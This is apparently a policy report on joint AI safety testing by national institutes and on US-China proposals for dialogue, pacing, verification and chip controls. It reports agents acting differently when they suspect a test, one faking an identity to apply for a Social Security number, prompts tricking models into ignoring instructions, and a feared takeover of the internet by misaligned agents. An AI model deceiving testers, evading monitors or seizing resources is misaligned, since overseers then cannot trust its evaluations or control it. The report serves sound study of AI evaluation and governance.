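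|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| **Singapore** | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| **United States** | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The scores differed this time because the Americans had spent longer on elicitation, or finding instructions that bring out a model's best work, not because anyone had made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user would get. For a danger like cyberattack, governments need to know what a determined user could get. If the two countries had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have restricted this one.

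### Ten languages and an AI judge

The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so the Network's second exercise concentrated on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some prompts requested private information, help with crimes or ways around copyright, and others were meant to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model judged the answers, and then people who knew each language checked them.

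On average, one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Both were usually a little safer in English, and the difference was largest for prompts meant to trick them. Japan's institute found that these prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese but 26.3% in English. A government that tested only in English would have badly underestimated that weakness.

The AI judge was too lenient. People considered 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, while the judge flagged only 41 of those and no others. The model's failure rate was therefore about 20% according to people and 10% according to the judge.

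The human markers also disagreed with one another. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so copying it there would not be infringement. The poem is still under copyright in Britain, where protection lasts 70 years after the author's death, because Eliot died in 1965. In another case, the French marker thought an answer gave usable instructions for defeating copyright protection, while the English marker thought a very similar answer was too vague to be useful.

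Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. That is reassuring about the markers, but better software can't remove the remaining disagreements if they come from different laws or different ideas of what counts as help.

The partners also had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya marked the Swahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures, and had no recorded right to repeat the test. The criticism seems fair, since a country in that position learns how two models behave in its language but not how to test later models on its own.

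Britain led a separate cybersecurity test in the same exercise. All the participants agreed on their prompts beforehand and used Inspect, a British testing program, which made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Network evidently took these steps because of the confusion over GSM8K.

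### Testing agents

The third exercise dealt with AI agents. The European Commission reports that the Network published the first results in July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the details.

Singapore led a test of AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks, a larger role than before. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not cause real harm. In one task, the user asked the agent to publish some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask what to do.

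One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Not every failure was dangerous, since an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer than it was. Canada's institute found that agents that completed a harmful task in English often finished only part of it in Farsi because they could not use the translated tools. The institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

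A few agents noticed that the situation was not real. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to use such "simulations" responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a second test, in which two open models tried to solve hacking puzzles. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle, and luck mattered a great deal. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 of them on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model has probability *p* of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

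$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If an attack has a 30% chance of working on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten. Two governments could therefore give the same model very different scores by allowing different numbers of attempts. An attacker can usually try again, so the higher figure is often more relevant.

Some of the puzzles were also faulty. In one, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model could have worked around most of these problems, but a government that took the scores at face value would have underestimated how dangerous both models were.

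### New names and new remits

Two of the leading institutes changed their names and purposes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, which focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and no longer works on bias or free speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess the models of foreign adversaries, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

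The American role in the joint tests shrank at about the same time. The American institute helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the analysis of the second, but it did not take part in the third, although the other institutes used its version of one set of hacking puzzles. The change of administration in January 2025 is a better explanation than the change of name, which can't have caused this by itself because it came only a few weeks before the Network published the results.

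The United States did not leave the Network, however. In 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance for outside testers, which UK AISI says builds partly on an American document. CAISI also tested Kimi K3 with the British that summer. The Trump administration is apparently still willing to collaborate on the risks it ranks high, especially with an ally that ranks them similarly.

CAISI's duty to guard against foreign regulation could make work with the EU awkward. The AI Office takes part in the Network's tests, but it can also fine American developers. An American official might hesitate to share a worrying result about an American model, because the AI Office could use it in a legal case, whereas sharing a testing method would be much safer.

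MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The work changed less than the new name suggests, since the first exercise was already about measurement methods. Measurement suits members who disagree about which risks matter, because a government worried about fraud and one worried about Chinese hackers both need to know how many attempts to give a model in a test.

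### China's counterpart

China has never belonged to the Network. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the British and American institutes. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, the association presents itself as China's representative in dialogue and collaboration with similar bodies abroad.

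Unlike CAISI, CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, as IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* explains, and it has no clear authority to evaluate frontier models for the government. Asia Society counts it among many Chinese bodies with an interest in the subject, including several ministries, the police and the army, and concludes that Beijing lacks an empowered evaluator. The United States has a similar problem, with several agencies competing to lead. A joint test would need someone in each country who could run it and promise that officials would look at the result.

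CnAISDA can at least convene meetings. In July 2026 it organised a closed one in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with evaluation and standards on the agenda, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Such a meeting is useful preparation for joint testing, but it involves much less cooperation than sharing code and logs.

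China's absence also limits the Network's testing. In the second exercise, Australia's institute marked the Mandarin answers and Canada's the Cantonese ones. The Canadian markers acknowledged that they judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. That standard is poorly suited to finding out whether a model is safe for people in Hong Kong or Guangzhou.

### What rivals could safely share

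Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without harming themselves. They consider four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival more than oneself. It might also expose unrelated sensitive information, such as weak points in a power grid, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

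They apply these to verification methods, shared protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure such as computers and testing software, and evaluations of the models themselves:

| | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises capabilities everywhere** | Unlikely if it only confirms a known claim | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Possible, because tools have many uses | Little directly, but a hard test can become a target |
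| **Helps the rival more** | Avoidable in many cases | Very little | Possible, though partners can see how others use a shared system | Yes, if partners share elicitation methods |
| **Exposes sensitive information** | Possible when inspecting chips or data centres | Little, if they avoid security details | Depends on the system; little for ordinary testing software | Serious for cyberattack and weapons, small for bias |
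| **Gives openings for harm** | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance | No direct access, but states may bend standards to suit themselves | Backdoors and misuse of computing power | Small for shared questions, larger with access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. If a country claimed that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power, a good verification tool would confirm or refute the claim without revealing how the model works or improving anyone's model. The greatest danger is a hidden flaw that lets one side cheat. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

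Protocols are easier still, because the partners write down what both already know. The partners might define an AI incident, for example, or set standards for protecting a model's files from theft without revealing how either country protects its own. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed. Western developers have made similar promises, so officials could start by comparing the public texts. But governments have sometimes used international standards to favour their own companies.

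Tests for weapons-related abilities are much harder to share. To find out whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps beginners get wrong, and a list of those steps would also help the beginner. Testers also need good elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, and methods that work in a test may also work in a product. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a way of improving answers, and developers have since built it into some models' standing instructions. Even a score can help a rival that wants a dangerous model to measure its progress.

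In the pilot exercise, the three institutes reconciled their maths scores by sharing code and logs, and the American reading score was higher because of better elicitation. Rivals testing for weapons capabilities would want to keep their code, logs and elicitation methods secret. They could exchange scores, but neither could tell whether a low score meant a safe model or a poor test. Secure environments that keep test questions private may eventually help, and researchers have built early versions.

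Joint testing is difficult for commercial rivals too. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same country and under the same laws, but *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they only came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of each kind of work, so their easiest areas may not be the most valuable. Research on verification is useful only if there is an agreement to verify. When American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, their governments had already signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, and it came into force in 1990. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they have announced no limit on the development of frontier models. Joint research on verifying such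 a limit would therefore prepare for a deal that may never come. It could still be worth doing, because the methods may take years to develop and a government is unlikely to accept a limit it can't check.

### Attempts at a common research agenda

Scientists have cooperated more readily than governments. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

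The International AI Safety Report has more official support than any other shared research effort on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio leads a large group of experts who review the published evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to prevent that harm. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. China, Britain and the EU backed the second full edition, but the United States did not.

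The report reviews evidence and imposes no duties, so the American decision may reflect an objection to any international body assessing the dangers of AI, though the administration might also have disliked particular findings. In the same month, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk. The decision did little scientific harm, since the experts could still use American research, but it did more political harm because American officials can now dismiss the report as other governments' work.

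The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from an April 2025 conference that drew over 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to Singapore AISI. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for research that competitors could share without losing an advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

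No government had to sign the Consensus, which probably made it easier to write but also means that it reveals little about official priorities. Its list is broad enough that a government could fund research on hacking, ignore loss of control and still claim to follow it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a smaller forum whose leading participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Governments have not adopted this target, and companies have not promised to meet it. The scientists next met in Beijing, where they produced the red lines, and then in Venice in September 2024, where they called for research on verification. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

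The dialogues, the Singapore Consensus and Bucknall and colleagues all favour work on verification, but their opinions are not independent. Bengio helped write the Consensus and is one of Bucknall's co-authors. Two of Bucknall's other co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. The agreement shows that well-informed people from rival countries can settle on an agenda, but not that officials who distrust each other would choose the same one.

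### When different priorities help

Different priorities can make joint work more productive, because copying a test costs much less than building one. Suppose Arvia and Belmark can each afford to build one good test. Arvia worries most about fraud and Belmark about cyberattack. If they share their tests, each gets two while paying to build only one. If both had put cyberattack first, they would have built two similar tests, which would help catch mistakes but cover fewer risks.

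The Network works partly through such swaps. Singapore led the work on languages and fraud, Britain led on hacking, and Kenya supplied Swahili speakers and some fraud tasks. But a swap is worth making only if each government cares enough about the other's subject to run the test and act on the result. The members also had to agree on what counted as a failure, and even friendly institutes found that difficult.

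Political content does not meet this condition at all, because a model that obeys China's content rules can fail the American check for censorship. Cyberattack is on all three powers' lists, but the best tests for it are too sensitive to share with a rival. Each country could still test its own models at home by a similar method, an approach known as "safety in parallel". The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed before the Shenzhen summit could support this if it covered basics such as the number of attempts and the time allowed.

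Joint work may be easier on loss of control. Bucknall and colleagues think it would be less risky for rivals to evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI than to evaluate the models themselves. For example, an institute could test whether a monitor detects an agent leaving its test environment. This test would not require any questions about weapons. TC260's latest framework describes models that deceive testers or refuse instructions, and the American plan calls for research on control. The two governments could probably agree on such a test, but they have not yet shown that they want it enough to assign staff.

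## Proposals for what Washington and Beijing should agree on first

American and Chinese officials have agreed to keep talking about AI, but they have published almost nothing about what they should settle first. In 2026, researchers and commentators in both countries suggested technical exchanges, emergency contacts, better-matched institutions, slower development, and a trade of computer chips for safety promises. These proposals differ in how much each side would reveal and what it would gain. Their value also depends on whether each side could tell if the other was complying, and whether the arrangement would outlast a trade dispute.

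### Comparing notes without bargaining

In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. The experts would start with cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would compare the tests developers run before release and the methods for keeping a model inside a safe environment.

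MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks in which neither side would trade concessions. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to the best American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing open models. Their precedent is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Both governments already favoured the policy in that statement, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

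Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would make its models safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. Sheehan puts more weight on what officials would learn about each other. Leaders who hear nothing about a rival's safety work will assume the worst and rush their own AI development. A Chinese official's assurance that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously" proves little, but detailed discussion often shows whether anyone has thought hard about it. Sheehan describes the result as confidence in the other side's understanding, which doesn't require trust in its intentions.

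Such knowledge might prevent a race if a government like Belmark in the earlier example had wrongly assumed that its rival didn't fear a catastrophe. It would not help if the assumption was correct.

The experts would have to reveal some of their testing methods. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, though nobody can measure safety so precisely. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests a more practical limit. Officials could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data.

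Compliance is hardly an issue because neither side promises anything, but that is also the plan's main weakness. A Chinese or American expert may fully understand a danger and still have no influence over the people who decide when to release a model.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* instead argues that talks are useful but the United States should accept no enforceable limits. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which also began with talks. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. That breach is a good argument against limits that nobody can check, but it doesn't apply to exchanging testing methods.

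### Someone to answer the call

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before a crisis occurs, such as an AI agent switching off power stations. Shared testing methods would be little use in such an emergency. An official who has dealt with the same counterpart for a year can better judge whether a strange warning is true.

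The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of loss of control. The institute's staff presented their work at forums in Shanghai and Beijing. If the two governments agreed on a list of warning signs, their officials would have something to discuss in quiet months.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

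The maritime talks are a less encouraging precedent than that suggests, because regular talks can survive a political dispute and still be suspended when the two sides most need them. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The balloon incident, when China's defence minister would not take an American call, happened during that gap.

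Xiao, of Tsinghua University, suggests that the two governments start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. These contacts would deal with unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large failures in critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. The arrangement could later grow into a formal crisis system. Each government would choose what to report, so a lack of reports could mean either that it had no incidents or that it had hidden one.

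A more basic problem, according to the Asia Society, is that neither country has an obvious person to take the call. Most of the people who understand frontier models lack the authority to act, while those with authority can't evaluate the models. Xiao also describes this gap. The Asia Society wants each country to have institutions that can test a model, define a dangerous level of ability and get a decision from top leaders.

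The United States is far from this. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In China, the foreign ministry can represent the country abroad but cannot direct the internet regulator, the security services or the army.

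The Asia Society also disagrees with the usual view that cybersecurity is the easiest place to begin. Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure, so American officials would be reluctant to discuss their defences. Biological and nuclear misuse might be easier to start with, because neither government wants the relevant knowledge to spread to third parties. The US Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories already have some experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024.

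Better institutions would make every other plan easier to carry out, but they are a slow first step. The Asia Society expects the wider process to take at least one or two years. A hotline staffed by two competent duty officers would take much less time to set up.

### What Chinese proposals ask for

Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals. The two governments could list the kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection and the AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. They could also work together against fraud and deepfakes. A technical working group would deal separately with malfunctions. For a show of goodwill, Xiao suggests child protection and jobs, which may be the least politically sensitive topics.

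A list of forbidden cyber activities would reveal little about either country's models. Its benefit would depend on whether the governments obeyed it themselves. Washington and Beijing could easily promise to stop criminals from attacking power grids, but a ban on state attacks would restrict their own spies and armed forces. Compliance would be hard to check because investigators often struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack.

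Xiao also asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and to let scientists meet without fear that doing so will cause them trouble when they travel. Washington went against the first request when it tightened chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes tougher conditions that China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out before the September talks. The two countries would have to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States would have to apply any rules to its own companies first, through investigations and outside audits. The broadcaster also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm.

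The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition. American officials have restricted American models more than Chinese ones, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits. This assessment is too generous, because the audits don't begin until January 2028 and the federal framework for testing models is still secret. Beijing could reasonably ask to see the rules before accepting that they are fair.

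The first condition is a better place to start, although the two sides would apply it differently. Washington would see a Chinese model that can break into banks as a security threat, while Beijing may see a complaint about it as an attack on a competitor. China also has not settled on one forum. In November its foreign ministry called for new international rules on AI-related cyber risks under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Xiao concedes that Beijing has not stated a clear agenda for the bilateral talks, which leaves Americans to write most of it.

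### Slowing down the frontier

The most ambitious proposals would change how fast the technology develops. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Pacing means giving safety work time to keep up, which does not require a complete halt.

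The Center for American Progress proposed a five-part plan for the September talks: an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint presidential statement about loss of control. The two governments later agreed to an incident channel and another exchange, but they published no shared definition and no plan to discuss pacing.

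The think tank hopes China will be interested because the Communist Party wants to stay in power. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, and Beijing probably thinks an American company under pressure from investors is more likely to release one than a Chinese company it can control. Beijing would therefore want to know what Washington is doing about American laboratories. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, has argued that honestly showing China what American researchers observe is a good way to influence it. The Center for American Progress therefore suggested opening with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident.

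The American government was not persuaded. Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. Trump has also resisted calls to slow down, arguing that this would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

Four days after Bessent's remark, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

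Amodei's plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
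- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation to follow a first step that Anthropic took alone. The legislation would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks.

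*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

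Given these figures and an American lead of about seven months, the United States could probably adopt a short waiting period alone without being overtaken, but it probably could not safely take Amodei's full year or two without China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If Beijing were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

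Amodei's critics also ask why he should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit the leading company. That doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason for governments to write the rules and choose the evaluators.

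Chinese critics objected to a different part of the essay, in which Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Amodei's hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that this contradicted Amodei's call for cooperation.

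This distrust extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models without him. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so, which suggests that even researchers who dislike the race may not accept rules set by an American company.

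Amodei answers the charge of contradiction by arguing that a bigger lead would let the United States slow down without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument, since the leader takes fewer risks when its rival is far behind. Chip controls make a slowdown more feasible for Washington by protecting that lead, but they also make it unattractive to Beijing, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. None of the pacing plans convincingly solves this problem.

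### What inspectors could verify

If governments did agree to slow down, inspectors could most easily check very large training runs, which need thousands of chips for months. If a run takes *C* calculations, and each chip does *r* calculations a second for *t* seconds, the number of chips it needs is

$$N = \frac{C}{rt}$$

Suppose two governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so a run of that size lasting 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. The chips, cooling and other equipment would use about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A site that big is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images don't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

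Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that chips equivalent to 290,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for ten such runs at once. An agreement that covered only declared data centres would therefore leave a large gap, at least until inspectors had traced most of those chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually verify agreements by combining several methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them. However, many of the devices do not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to break them.

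Limits on deployment raise other problems. A company could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model it tested. Without seeing the model's contents, inspectors could later confirm that the public service runs the same model. But this check would not reveal a second, untested model running privately. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so a private copy would be easier to hide than a training run.

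Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside, because a company using a new model for research looks much like one using it for routine office work. Someone inside the company would have to see what the staff were doing. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, which is a good model within one country. But neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside companies such as DeepSeek or Anthropic. Each government could embed its own evaluators, but each would then have to trust the other's reports.

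### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would relax its export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures in return.

The controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later to cover those too. In December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) explains. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 there if the government received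 a 25% share. On 16 November 2026, Washington tightened its restrictions again.

China argues that these controls undermine cooperation. In Beijing's view, a government that calls AI risk a shared problem while cutting off a rival's chips is mainly trying to win. New restrictions just before a meeting make this worse by embarrassing the Chinese officials who argued for holding it. Controls also give Chinese engineers a reason to treat every American safety proposal as another attempt to hold them back. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI.

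Supporters of the controls reply that chips are America's most important advantage. In a paper on where the rivalry might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, doesn't think they rule out cooperation on safety.

American writers who favour dialogue also reject trading chips for cooperation on safety. Sheehan thinks real progress on safety takes sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it works on the problem only as a concession. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only chips. Singer would reject the deal in 2026, as Washington did in 2024.

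The best reason for their view is that the United States could not take back chips after delivering them, whereas China could stop testing its models the following week. Extra chips might also narrow the gap between the two countries in the AI race, which could encourage both to take less care over safety. Washington could deliver the chips in stages and stop if China broke the agreement, but it would still need a way to detect violations.

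Washington has less standing to call chips non-negotiable than it did in 2024. When it let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal on Chinese magnets. If chips can be exchanged for magnets and a share of revenue, China may reasonably ask why they can't be exchanged for AI safety concessions. Washington could fairly answer that magnet shipments are easier to verify than safety commitments.

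A limited trade might be possible if the United States sold chips that report their location, which would also help inspectors enforce a limit on training. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, so Beijing would probably see location-tracking chips as spying equipment.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What each side reveals | What it gains | How to check compliance | In a trade dispute |
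|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical exchange** (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Methods for testing and reducing risk | Better safety work at home | Little to check | Easy to cancel, but also to restart |
| **Safety in parallel** (Sheehan) | Methods and general plans | The same, and a better idea of the rival's intentions | Expert questioning | Domestic work continues; meetings may stop |
| **Matching institutions** (Asia Society) | Who is responsible for what | Officials who can act on an agreement | The new bodies are visible, their influence less so | Likely to survive, since each country builds its own |
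| **Crisis contact** (Kelly and colleagues; Godek and Elmgren) | Incidents it chooses to report | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Test calls show that the line works, not that reports are complete | Uncertain, as the maritime talks showed |
| **Action against criminal misuse** (Xiao) | Warnings and protected types of target | Help against shared enemies | Hard where states carry out attacks themselves | Vulnerable to new sanctions |
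| **Pacing** (Center for American Progress; Amodei) | Eventually, training plans and computing use | Time for safety research | Partly possible for large runs; very hard for internal use | Poor, because each side must keep trusting the limit |
| **Chips for safety** | Enough about Chinese safety work to satisfy Washington | Chips for China; safer Chinese models for the US | Easy to count deliveries, hard to check safety | Very poor, because it is a trade deal |

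Crisis contact and technical exchange look like the best first agreements, because each still has some value if the other side behaves badly. Both would be safer if run by officials who don't negotiate tariffs, since a trade dispute should not interrupt communication in a crisis. Limiting the pace of AI development could achieve far more, and the two governments can study how to verify a limit long before they agree to one.

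### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

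The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption that are based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The public had heard part of this three days earlier, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government networks to switch faster, and eight technology companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger and the price of bitcoin plunged. Britain's cybersecurity agency issued a similar call (Segal, 2026, *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*). *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*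 (The Record, 2026) reported that the Americans had briefed the British.

There is no public sign that they briefed Beijing. CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) had reported the American warning by 4 December, so Chinese officials could at least have learned of it from their state broadcaster.

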